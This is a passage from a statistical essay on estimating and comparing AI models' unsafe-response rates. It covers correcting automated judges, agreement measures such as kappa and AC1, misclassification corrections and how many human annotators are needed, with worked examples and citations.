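Gligorić and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o and 500 human labels on politeness, political bias and attitudes to global warming. It increased the effective number of human labels by 30% to 319%. The gains were 30% and 64% on the two tasks that estimated a simple rate, and these are the better guide for safety rates. A simpler method that chose responses uniformly and fixed λ at 1 did 17% and 8% worse than human labels alone on the two politeness tasks.

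They also calculated 90% intervals from the model's labels alone. On the global warming task, none of these intervals contained the true value, and the estimate was in the wrong direction. Yet the model agreed with people more on this task than on any other, with a kappa of 0.57. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. The judge in the R-Judge test had the same kappa.

### When the correction fails

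The correction works only if the human sample is random or its selection probabilities are known. Suppose the judge flags 5% of responses, annotators check only flagged ones, and they find 40% of those to be safe. The average human-minus-judge difference in this sample is −40 points, so the corrected unsafe rate would be 5% − 40 points, or −35%. A negative rate is obviously wrong, but smaller errors of this kind are harder to notice. If annotators skip long responses or those in unfamiliar languages, for example, the correction doesn't account for the judge's errors on those responses.

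Estimating the correction on the old model and reusing it for the new one saves labels, but with the difference estimator the correction cancels when the two rates are subtracted, so the comparison depends entirely on the judge. For example, if the judge rates 12% of one model's responses and 8% of the other's as unsafe, adding 3 points to each gives 15% and 11%, and the difference is still 4 points.

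Sharing other corrections between models can make the error larger. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw labels from two judges placed it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. A shared Rogan–Gladen correction, which uses the judge's error rates, increased this gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with intervals that excluded zero. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model placed Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at 14.9 and 13.7 points.

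The judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measured this as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The values were 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma, and 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. These labels concern correctness rather than safety, but a judge could also be better at recognising one model's unsafe responses than another's.

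Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model, with confidence intervals, and saying whether the same correction was applied to both models. If the judge performs poorly or unevenly, the developer should make a weaker claim instead of choosing the estimator with the most favourable result. Checking whether two models can share a correction requires human labels on responses from both, so sharing one saves much less labelling than expected.

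## What do labelling errors do to the difference?

The corrections for automated judges treat human labels as correct, but annotators make errors too. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe responses that an annotator labels unsafe, and specificity is the share of truly safe responses labelled safe. An annotator with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 misses one in five unsafe responses and wrongly flags one in twenty safe ones.

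Developers can rarely measure either number directly, because nobody has a list of the true labels. Most instead report how often their annotators agree.

### Four measures of agreement

Suppose two annotators label the same 200 responses from the old model:

| | B says unsafe | B says safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says unsafe | 20 | 13 | 33 |
| A says safe | 13 | 154 | 167 |
| Total | 33 | 167 | 200 |

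Percent agreement is (20 + 154)/200, or 87%, but this includes agreement by chance. If both annotators had labelled 16.5% of the responses unsafe at random, they would still have agreed on 0.165² + 0.835², or 72%, of them.

Cohen's kappa, from 1960, subtracts this chance agreement. If *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ the agreement expected by chance,

kappa = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ)

which is (0.870 − 0.724)/(1 − 0.724) = 0.53 here. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators.

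Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement (13%) and *D*ₑ is the disagreement we would expect if we paired all 400 labels at random. Of these labels, 66 are unsafe and 334 are safe, so *D*ₑ is 2 × 66 × 334/(400 × 399), or 27.6%, and alpha is also 0.53. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend alpha when some annotators have not seen every item.

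Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. For two labels the term is 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of responses labelled unsafe. Here the term is 27.6%, which gives an AC1 of 0.82, compared with a kappa of 0.53 for the same labels. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* explains that Kilem Gwet objects to kappa because its chance agreement can approach 100%, when he holds that it should never exceed 50%.

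### Why kappa falls when unsafe responses are rare

Suppose both annotators have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and err independently of each other. If 15% of responses are truly unsafe, they agree on

0.15 × (0.80² + 0.20²) + 0.85 × (0.95² + 0.05²) = 87%

of them. The same calculation for other rates gives this table:

| Truly unsafe | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
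| 50% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 15% | 87% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 8% | 89% | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| 2% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.89 |

If the true rates in the running example were 15% and 8%, kappa would be 0.53 for the old model and 0.42 for the new one. The annotators worked the same way on both models, but a reader could easily conclude from the lower kappa that they took less care over the new one. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls this combination of high agreement and low kappa the "kappa paradox".

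The paradox appears in published safety labels. In *CourtGuard* (2026), which tests a system for judging safety, three annotators labelled responses to several kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). On 100 responses to the DAN jailbreak, they were unanimous 92% of the time and kappa was 0.53. On 100 responses to AutoDAN, they were unanimous only 83% of the time, but kappa was 0.77. If all three labelled every response, these figures imply that the rarer label made up about 6% of the labels for DAN and nearly half for AutoDAN, which explains the difference in kappa.

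Critics of kappa often recommend AC1 instead. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) does so after comparing the two on ratings of 57 clinical trials. But AC1 rises as unsafe responses become rarer, which can be falsely reassuring. When 2% of responses are truly unsafe, the annotators in the table wrongly flag 4.9% of all responses and correctly flag 1.6%, so three-quarters of their unsafe labels are wrong. Their AC1 is still 0.89, whereas their kappa of 0.18 is low enough to suggest a problem.

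Kraus and Kroll advise researchers to report a chance-corrected score rather than percent agreement. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports both, because skewed labels can lower kappa and alpha even when judges nearly always agree. Reporting both is better when labels are rare, but publishing the four counts for each model is better still, because readers can calculate any of these measures from them.

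Many papers translate kappa into words using a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977. On this scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and values above 0.80 are "almost perfect". Landis and Koch described the divisions as arbitrary, and other statisticians have drawn them elsewhere. Joseph Fleiss, for example, called anything above 0.75 excellent. Such scales don't account for how common the rarer label is or what the labels are for. A kappa of 0.6 might be high enough to detect a 20-point difference between two models but far too low to detect a 2-point one.

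The scale makes even less sense for AC1. In the comparison of the two measures on personality disorder diagnoses, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.57 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.76 ("substantial"). The radiology paper says researchers should not apply the Landis and Koch labels to AC1 at all.

### When the errors are the same for both models

Agreement matters because of what it suggests about the errors in the two rates. For a true unsafe rate π, the rate that annotators report is, on average,

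observed rate = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

The first part counts the unsafe responses they catch and the second counts their false alarms. If both models' responses have the same sensitivity and specificity, subtracting one observed rate from the other removes the constant part, leaving

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

The multiplier is called Youden's *J*, and for our annotators it is 0.80 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.75. True rates of 15% and 8% would appear as 16.25% and 11%. The difference would shrink from 7 points to 5.25, and the relative reduction from 47% to 32%.

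Chance variation doesn't shrink along with the difference, so 80% power now takes about 666 labels per model instead of 322, by the sample-size formula used earlier. With 200 labels per model, power falls from 60% to 34%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that such errors push low rates up and high rates down. For our annotators, false alarms and misses cancel out at a true rate of 20%. Safety rates are usually well below that, so false alarms cause most of the distortion. Suppose the true rates are 1% and 0.5%. The annotators would report about 5.8% and 5.4%, so a halving of the unsafe rate would look like a 7% fall. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 58,600 labels per model, compared with 4,670 if the labels had no errors.

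False alarms have a similar effect in simulated vaccine studies. In *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, a test that missed some infections but never gave a false alarm changed the estimated odds ratio by at most 3%, provided it missed the same share in vaccinated and unvaccinated people. When the test gave false alarms for 1% of uninfected people (a specificity of 0.99), the vaccine always looked noticeably less effective, with median errors in the odds ratio of 8% to 38%.

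Equal errors bias a result towards no difference, or "towards the null" as epidemiologists say. But significant estimates from small studies tend to be too large, so developers who find a significant difference despite noisy labels can't conclude, as some do, that the true difference must be even larger. With true rates of 15% and 8%, 200 labels per model and the annotators above, an estimate has to reach about 6.7 points to be significant. Dividing 6.7 by 0.75 to correct for labelling error gives 8.9, so every significant estimate would overstate the true difference of 7 points after this correction.

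### When the errors differ between the models

Suppose that 10% of each model's responses are truly unsafe and that sensitivity is 0.80 for both. Specificity is 0.95 for the old model and 0.98 for the new one, perhaps because the new model adds polite warnings that make its safe responses look safer. The observed rates are

- old model: 0.80 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 12.5%
- new model: 0.80 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 9.8%

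The new model appears 2.7 points safer, although the two models are equally safe. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* calls this differential misclassification.

Because most responses are safe, differences in specificity matter more than differences in sensitivity. At a true unsafe rate of 10%, a 3-point gap in specificity creates a false difference of 2.7 points, while a 3-point gap in sensitivity creates one of only 0.3. Differential error could explain the entire difference in the running example. If both models had a true unsafe rate of 10%, annotators would report 15% and 8% if they caught 80% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 14 of the old model's 180 safe responses but none of the new model's.

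Differential error can also hide a real difference or reverse it. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) tested Arabic language models with three automated judges. Two of the judges, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4, gave Karnak 1 a much higher unsafe rate than ALLaM 2 (19.8% against 4.4%, and 8.8% against 1.5%). The third, PolyGuard, gave Karnak 0.8% and ALLaM 2.0%. When people checked 1,440 responses, they found that PolyGuard had detected only 6.7% of the unsafe ones. Judging by its overall accuracy, it had also flagged about 2.5% of the safe ones. If these error rates were the same for both models, they would shrink the difference almost to nothing but would not reverse it. So if the other two judges ranked the models correctly, PolyGuard's error rates must have differed between the two models.

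Differential error can arise when annotators know which model wrote a response. It can also arise from features of the responses, such as length, tone, language or technical difficulty, even when annotators don't know the model.

High agreement between annotators does not rule out any of these problems. In the example with 10% truly unsafe responses, two annotators who erred independently would agree on 88% of the old model's responses and 93% of the new one's, which most readers would find reassuring. If the annotators made identical mistakes because they had learned the same faulty rule, agreement would be 100% and kappa would be 1, but the false difference would still be 2.7 points. Kraus and Kroll retell a cautionary tale about researchers who got their annotators to agree on levels of violence in television programmes, but whose scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same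 category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime series full of fights.

A developer who has a trusted second opinion on some responses can check for differential error by counting mistakes separately for each model. A model's net error is the number of false alarms minus the number of misses, as a share of all its responses. The false difference is one model's net error minus the other's. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) made this check on a judge from the same company as one of the four models it was judging. The judge's net error was −4.1 points for that company's model and −3.9 for the other three, so there was no sign of favouritism. But the judge made only 24 errors in total, so the check could have missed a difference of several points.

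### Correcting the two rates

If a developer knows the sensitivity and specificity, they can turn the formula for the observed rate round to recover the true one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the result for medical screening tests in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the annotators in the running example had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. Correcting for their errors changes the observed 15% to (0.15 − 0.05)/0.75, or 13.3%, and the observed 8% to 4.0%. The difference grows from 7 to 9.3 points and the relative reduction from 47% to 70%. Much of that change depends on the assumed specificity, so a developer who wants to claim that unsafe responses fell by 70% needs good evidence for that specificity.

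When the error rates are known exactly and equal for both models, the correction divides the difference and both ends of its interval by 0.75. The interval of 0.8 to 13.2 points becomes 1.0 to 17.6. The p-value stays the same because the estimate and its standard error grow by the same factor. The correction therefore makes the estimated difference larger but adds no evidence that a difference exists.

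In practice the developer has to estimate the error rates, for example by asking experts to decide the true labels of some responses. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of one corrected rate that includes this extra uncertainty:

[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − π)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + π² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁ ] / *J*²

Here *p* is the observed rate among *n* labels, π is the corrected rate, *Se* and *Sp* are sensitivity and specificity, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of truly unsafe and truly safe responses that the experts checked. (Lee and colleagues write it for correct and incorrect answers, but the algebra is the same.) Suppose the annotators caught 40 of 50 truly unsafe responses and cleared 95 of 100 truly safe ones. The intervals are then:

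| Error rates | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 7.0 points | 0.8 to 13.2 |
| Known exactly, equal for both models | 9.3 points | 1.0 to 17.6 |
| Estimated once from 150 expert labels and shared | 9.3 points | 0.9 to 17.8 |
| Estimated separately, 150 expert labels per model | 9.3 points | −1.9 to 20.6 |

Using one set of error rates for both sides of the comparison hardly widens the interval, because most of the uncertainty cancels in the subtraction. But this is valid only if the error rates are equal. Estimating them separately allows them to differ, and the difference in safety rates is then no longer significant. About 43% of the variance in the last row comes from uncertainty about specificity and only 3% from uncertainty about sensitivity, so the experts should spend most of their time on safe responses. Lee and colleagues suggest checking about ten responses of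 each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

Before using one correction for both models, a developer has to compare sensitivity and specificity separately, because models with the same *J* can still need different corrections. In Fiedler's comparison of two models on mathematics questions, the true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, and the interval for the difference in *J* included zero with both judges. The shared correction still made one model look 8.9 points worse with one judge and 5.7 points worse with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. Suppose two models are both unsafe 10% of the time, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 on one, and 0.77 and 0.98 on the other. *J* is the same for both, but their observed unsafe rates are 12.5% and 9.5%.

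The correction also fails when unsafe responses are rarer than false alarms. If specificity is 0.95 and annotators label 3% of responses unsafe, the corrected rate is −2.7%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which corrects a classifier's errors in this way, sets negative results to zero. It also draws new values of sensitivity and specificity in each round of its bootstrap, so the final interval includes their uncertainty. The study of recommenders had only three labels for estimating specificity on one data set, where three of the four corrected rates were negative. With so few labels, the honest course is to report the uncorrected rate and say that its error is unknown.

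### What does agreement say about accuracy?

Without expert labels, a developer might try to infer accuracy from agreement. This is possible under two strong assumptions: the annotators err independently, and sensitivity and specificity are equal. If both equal *s*, two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so agreement is *s*² + (1 − *s*)². Since *J* is 2*s* − 1, a little algebra gives

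*J*² = 2 × agreement − 1

Agreement of 87% then implies a *J* of 0.86, so each annotator is right about 93% of the time and a true difference of 7 points appears as 6.0. *J* falls to 0.77 at 80% agreement and 0.63 at 70%.

These values are usually too optimistic. The annotators with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 also agree on 87% of responses when 15% are unsafe, but their *J* is 0.75. Errors that annotators share make the values even more optimistic, because they raise agreement while lowering accuracy.

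In published studies, annotators tend to agree well on whether a model refused but less well on how much it helped. In *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026), kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.74 to 0.82 for refusals but 0.49 to 0.61 for separating substantive help from cautious partial compliance. In *SalamahBench*, two experts agreed on overall safety labels for 86% of responses, with a kappa of 0.71. They agreed on refusals for 91% of responses, but kappa was lower, at 0.67, probably because one label was much more common than the other.

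*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, is unusual in giving confidence intervals for kappa. The interval was 0.69 to 0.85 for 198 outputs labelled by two experts, and 0.57 to 0.91 for the 40 borderline cases among them. On the usual scale, the second interval runs from "moderate" to "almost perfect" agreement.

Automated judges often agree with people about as much as people agree with each other. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, kappa between GPT-4o and human annotators ranged from 0.56 on ambiguous prompts to 0.71 on harmful instructions. *Chain of Risk* (2026) had three people and two automated judges label 80 samples of models' reasoning and final answers. On the final answers, kappa was 0.68 between people and 0.74 between people and judges, which the paper cites as support for using the judges. With only 80 samples,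 the 0.06 gap could easily be chance. A judge can also match people closely because it makes the same mistakes they do.

If half the responses are unsafe and the two assumptions hold, kappa equals *J*². A typical kappa of 0.7 would then mean a *J* of 0.84, which would shrink a 7-point difference to about 5.9 points. That loss is tolerable, but differential error is a larger danger, and a single kappa for both models combined does not show it.

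### Estimating accuracy without the true labels

With several annotators per response, statistics can do better than this rule of thumb. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a method for doctors who disagreed about the same patients. It is a latent-class model, which means that it treats each response as belonging to one of two hidden classes, truly safe or truly unsafe. Each annotator has their own sensitivity and specificity. A computer estimates everything together:

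1. It takes the majority label of each response as a first guess at the truth.
2. It calculates each annotator's sensitivity and specificity against these guesses.
3. It uses them to recalculate the probability that each response is unsafe, giving more weight to reliable annotators.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose 15% of responses are unsafe and three annotators each have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. If two say "unsafe" and one says "safe", the odds that the response is unsafe are

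(0.15/0.85) × (0.80/0.05)² × (0.20/0.95) = 9.5

or a probability of 90%. An annotator who flags nearly everything has a low specificity, so their "unsafe" would raise the odds much less.

The method can work only if the labels provide at least as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. Two annotators labelling one model's responses produce four counts with a fixed total, which gives three independent numbers. There are five unknowns (the unsafe rate and each annotator's sensitivity and specificity), so no unique answer exists. Three annotators give seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough to estimate them but not to test the model's assumptions. Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed in 1980 that two annotators are enough if they label two groups with different true rates. An old and a new model could serve as the two groups, but Hui and Walter's method assumes that each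 annotator's error rates are the same in both, which rules out differential error.

Dawid and Skene's model also assumes that annotators err independently once we know the true label, and that every unsafe response is equally easy to recognise. Neither is likely for safety labels, because some harms are obvious and others take expert knowledge to spot. If all three annotators miss the same subtle harm, the model classifies those responses as safe and estimates that the annotators are highly accurate. If two annotators misread the guidelines in the same way and the third reads them correctly, it will probably rate the third as unreliable. Small samples also make the estimates imprecise. With 16 truly unsafe responses, the estimate of one annotator's sensitivity has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, even if the true labels are known. The model is useful for finding careless annotators,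 but it cannot replace expert labels as evidence of accuracy.

### What if a response has more than one right label?

Everything so far assumes that each response has one true label that annotators either find or miss. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that this is often false. A response that quotes a racist slogan to explain it may be offensive under one reasonable reading of the guidelines and acceptable under another. An annotator who sees both readings still has to choose one label, and that label doesn't show their doubt.

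Guerdan and colleagues distinguish this forced choice from a response set, in which the annotator marks every label that could reasonably apply. They prove that forced choices do not determine the response sets unless the instructions specify how to choose when both labels fit. In the running example, suppose that 30% of the annotators who chose "safe" would also have accepted "unsafe". The share of response sets that include "unsafe" would then be 40.5% for the old model and 35.6% for the new one. The difference would shrink from 7 to 4.9 percentage points, and the relative reduction from 47% to 12%.

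Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters for automated judges, using eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks. The judges that agreed best with people's forced choices were often poor at reproducing people's response sets. In one task, choosing the judge by a standard forced-choice measure added 28 points to the error in the estimated rate. The human ratings came from existing data sets that contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often people would have accepted a second label. They varied this assumption over the range they had measured in the judges. The experiments show that the problem can be large, but they don't measure how large it is among human annotators.

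*SalamahBench* gives some idea of how labelling can affect a real comparison. In it, Qwen3Guard could label a response "controversial" if its harmfulness depended on context. Karnak's unsafe rate was 19.8% if controversial responses counted as unsafe and 9.1% if they didn't. ALLaM's was 4.4% or 1.5%. ALLaM had the lower rate either way, but the difference was 15.4 points under the first rule and 7.6 under the second. Publishing both differences takes almost no extra work and lets readers see how much the result depends on the doubtful cases.

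Some researchers go further and treat all disagreement as information about people's values, so that no annotator's label is more correct than another's. Kraus and Kroll reject this, because every set of labels also contains plain mistakes. For example, in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) fitted a simple set of rules to each person's labels in DICES, a data set in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. They found that some annotators had labelled a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's response. Better instructions would fix this misunderstanding.

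Other disagreements in DICES were harder to dismiss as mistakes. Some annotators thought it unsafe for the chatbot to change the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark, and the guidelines did not specify whether it was. Oesterling and colleagues also found differences between demographic groups, including cases where college-educated annotators objected to casual medical advice that others accepted. A majority vote removes such views along with the mistakes. Oesterling and colleagues' method identifies where an annotator departs from safety experts' labels, but people must still judge which departures are errors.

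Guerdan and colleagues' first recommendation is to write instructions for labelling doubtful responses. Kraus and Kroll warn that trying to define a vague idea exhaustively can produce high agreement on a measure that nobody recognises, as with the television programmes. A written rule seems worth that risk when comparing two models, because without one the annotators may resolve their doubts differently for each model. The result is then the difference in how often the two models' responses are unsafe under that rule, so the developer should publish the rule with it.

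## How many annotators are needed?

The corrections for labelling error treat the annotators as fixed. But a developer who hires three people could have hired three others, who would have set a different threshold between safe and unsafe. Annotators are a sample, just as prompts are, and readers usually take "the new model is safer" to mean that other people following the same guidelines would agree.

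The choice of annotators adds uncertainty except when a company's policy team decides what counts as unsafe and does all the labelling itself, because the team then doesn't stand in for anyone else. The result describes how that team judges the two models, much as a result from a fixed list of prompts describes that list.

### Strictness and leaning

Suppose four annotators each label a very large number of responses from both models:

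| Annotator | Old model unsafe | New model unsafe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 13% | 7 points |
| B | 10% | 3% | 7 points |
| C | 12% | 12% | 0 points |
| D | 18% | 4% | 14 points |

A and B average 15% and 8%, and so do C and D. A is much stricter than B, but that strictness affects both rates equally, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. C and D disagree about how much safer the new model is. Perhaps the new model attaches warnings to risky advice, and D thinks a warning makes the advice safe while C does not. A developer who happened to hire two people like C would find no improvement.

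Strictness cancels only if each annotator labels the same number of responses from both models. Suppose three people label the old model's responses and three others label the new model's, and that annotators' strictness varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference in strictness between the two teams then adds a standard error of 8.2 points, compared with 3.2 points from sampling responses. The developer can't correct for this afterwards, because a stricter team and a less safe model have the same effect on the labels.

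### Three parts of the variance

Suppose each model has *n* responses, each response gets *k* labels, and *A* annotators share the work equally across both models. The variance of the difference is then approximately

*R*/*n* + *L*²/*A* + *E*/(*n* × *k*)

- *R*/*n* is the response part. It reflects chance in which responses entered the sample, since people in general find some responses more unsafe than others.
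- *L*²/*A* is the annotator part. *L* is the standard deviation of the annotators' own old-minus-new differences, as in the last column of the table.
- *E*/(*n* × *k*) is the residual part, which comes from slips and from one person's reaction to one particular response.

Labeling a new response reduces both the response part and the residual part, while labeling an old response a second time reduces only the residual part. Only adding annotators reduces the annotator part, even if the total number of labels stays the same.

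In the running example, *R* and *E* add up to 0.2011, the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) for the two models. Kappa is roughly *R*'s share of that total, so *R* and *E* are about equal when kappa is 0.5. With one label per response, it doesn't matter how the total is split between *R* and *E*, and the first and last parts together give the familiar standard error of 3.2 points.

The annotator part comes on top. If *L* is 5 points, three annotators add 25/3, or 8.3, to a variance of 10.1 (in squared percentage points). The standard error rises to 4.3 points and the 95% interval becomes −1.4 to 15.4. The table shows how this changes with more annotators, always with 200 labels per model:

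| Annotators | Interval if *L* is known to be 5 points | Interval if the developer has to estimate it | False alarms if the analysis ignores annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.4 to 15.4 | −11.5 to 25.5 | 15% |
| 5 | −0.6 to 14.6 | −3.8 to 17.8 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1 to 13.9 | −1.0 to 15.0 | 8% |
| 30 | 0.5 to 13.5 | 0.3 to 13.7 | 6% |

The last column gives the false-alarm rate, which is the chance that the ordinary formula gives a significant difference between two models that annotators in general would rate the same. It should be 5%. More labels from the same people raise it further. With 2,000 labels per model from three annotators, the ordinary interval extends only 2 points on either side, and the false-alarm rate is 52%. The correct interval extends at least 5.7 points on either side, however many responses those three annotators label.

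The value of 5 points is an assumption, and three annotators are too few to check it. The true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times an estimate based on three values, compared with 0.8 to 1.3 times an estimate based on thirty. The third column allows for this uncertainty by using the simple t-test for few clusters, which treats each annotator's difference as a single observation. The multiplier is 4.30 for three annotators and 2.05 for thirty. The test works if each annotator has their own set of responses.

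### Eight times too many false alarms

*How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) surveyed papers from 2017 to 2019 that presented new programs for summarising text, and found 95 studies in which people had compared programs. Only 26 of the 95 fully described who had judged what, and 58 did not give enough information to work out how many annotators had taken part. A study that reports three judgements per summary for 100 summaries, for example, could have used anywhere from three annotators to 300.

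Steen and Markert then ran their own experiments on how coherent and how repetitive summaries were. For each task, 60 annotators judged five summaries of each of 100 news articles, with three people judging each summary. They estimated how much annotators varied in harshness and in which program they preferred from the ratings on a seven-point scale, and used these estimates to simulate studies of equally good programs.

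In simulated studies with 100 articles and three judgements per summary, standard tests found a significant difference about 40% of the time when the same three annotators judged every summary, instead of the intended 5%. With 60 annotators, the rate was still about 8%. Steen and Markert suggest the same two remedies as for related prompts. One is a mixed model, which here lets annotators differ in both harshness and preference. The alternative is a simple test on the averages from separate groups of annotators and articles.

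They also compared two ways of allocating the same number of judgements. In a crossed design, several annotators judge the same summaries. In a nested design, each annotator gets a separate set of articles and judges every program's summaries of them. The nested design had more power in every comparison, especially in small studies. This agrees with an earlier mathematical result by Judd, Westfall and Kenny. It also fits the variance formula above, in which repeated judgements of one summary reduce only the residual part.

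Many researchers ask for several judgements per item because annotators often disagree. Steen and Markert's annotators also disagreed a lot, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.18 and 0.43. But when Steen and Markert split each study at random into halves with different annotators and different articles, the programs' average scores in the two halves correlated at 0.91 to 0.98. A comparison can therefore be reliable despite low agreement on single items, provided enough people take part. The same reasoning applies to safety labels, though the exact figures may not, because these were quality ratings.

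### The case for more than ten raters per item

Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a post for practitioners, Korn and Welty (2026) say that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten.

The post draws on simulations in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024). The researchers fitted statistical distributions to real ratings, such as ratings of how toxic online comments are, then generated artificial ratings for a simulated pool of people and two models. One model matched the people's distribution and the other was a distorted copy. They tested whether more items or more raters per item would better separate the two models when the total number of ratings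 was fixed. When the score was the average distance between a model's mean rating and the people's mean rating, more raters helped, in some cases up to about 100 per item. Even with 1,000 items, this score needed at least 25 raters per item to reach significance. When the score was instead the number of items on which each model came closer to the people's ratings, more items helped more.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended this to labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", with total budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings. For three of the paper's five data sets, the table gives the smallest budget that separated the models and the best number of raters per item at that budget. Accuracy is how often a model's most common label matches the raters' most common label. Total variation measures how far the model's whole distribution of labels is from the raters' distribution.

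| Data set | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (social media comments) | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| DICES (chatbot conversations) | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| D3code (offensive language, 21 countries) | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

With 120 raters per item, 1,000 ratings cover only eight comments. Eight are enough in the simulation because it distorts the worse model's answers on every item. Two real language models may differ on only a small share of prompts, and a sample of eight could easily miss every prompt where they differ.

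These simulations also treated the ratings of different items as independent, as if no rater worked on more than one. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, removed that assumption by resampling real raters and keeping each person's ratings together. In the toxicity data, where the same people had rated batches of 20 comments, the number of ratings needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. On DICES, with 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy was 0.045 when the analysis tracked raters and 0.019 when it did not. This supports Steen and Markert's warning that ignoring who gave each label makes results look more certain than they are.

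### Why the advice conflicts

The Google and Rochester studies compare how well two models predict people's ratings of a fixed set of texts. If 70% of people find a comment toxic, a good model should predict roughly 70%, and a researcher needs many raters to tell 70% from 40%. In a comparison of safety rates, people label the models' own responses, and the developer needs only the average for each model. A few labels on each of many responses estimate that average well, even if they give little information about any single response.

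Homan and colleagues acknowledge that when people rate what models generate, the comparison no longer uses reference ratings and needs a different score, although the basic method stays the same. They did not run that version. Korn and Welty also say that adding items helps more than adding raters if the goal is to match the majority vote. Even that rule is not settled, since the 2026 study found that accuracy on DICES and D3code was highest with 40 to 100 raters per item. But a safety rate does not measure accuracy against other people's ratings, so neither result determines how to estimate one.

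Many raters per response are worth paying for when the verdict on each response matters, or when the developer wants to know which responses people disagree about. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, found that the average of three random DICES raters correlated at only 0.72 with the average of all 112 raters analyzed, while the averages of two random halves of the pool correlated at 0.95. Three labels therefore give only a rough estimate of a large group's opinion of one conversation.

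### Who the annotators are

Hiring more annotators of the same kind reduces chance variation but not the effect of choosing that kind. The DICES data set shows how large this effect can be. Its 123 raters, all from the United States, judged conversations in which other people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports that 33% of the ratings were "unsafe" after 19 careless raters were removed.

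Safety experts had labelled the same conversations. In 30% of them, the expert label was unsafe and the crowd's majority label was safe. The reverse happened in 4%, so the unsafe rate was 26 points higher by the experts' labels than by the crowd's majority vote. If two developers each reported one of these rates without saying who did the labelling, their chatbots would appear to differ greatly in safety.

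The mix of annotators also matters. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) modelled safety ratings by background and found that younger raters were more likely to call a conversation unsafe. Race mattered mainly in combination with other factors. For example, South Asian women were more likely than white raters to say "unsafe", and East Asian women were less likely. Nearly half of the 104 raters that Aroyo and colleagues kept were Generation Z, so an older pool would probably have given a lower rate of "unsafe" ratings.

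If the same pool labels both models, a difference of this kind cancels in the subtraction unless the groups also lean. Suppose younger annotators would call 20% of the old model's responses and 10% of the new model's unsafe, and older annotators 10% and 6%. The running example could then come from a pool that is half young:

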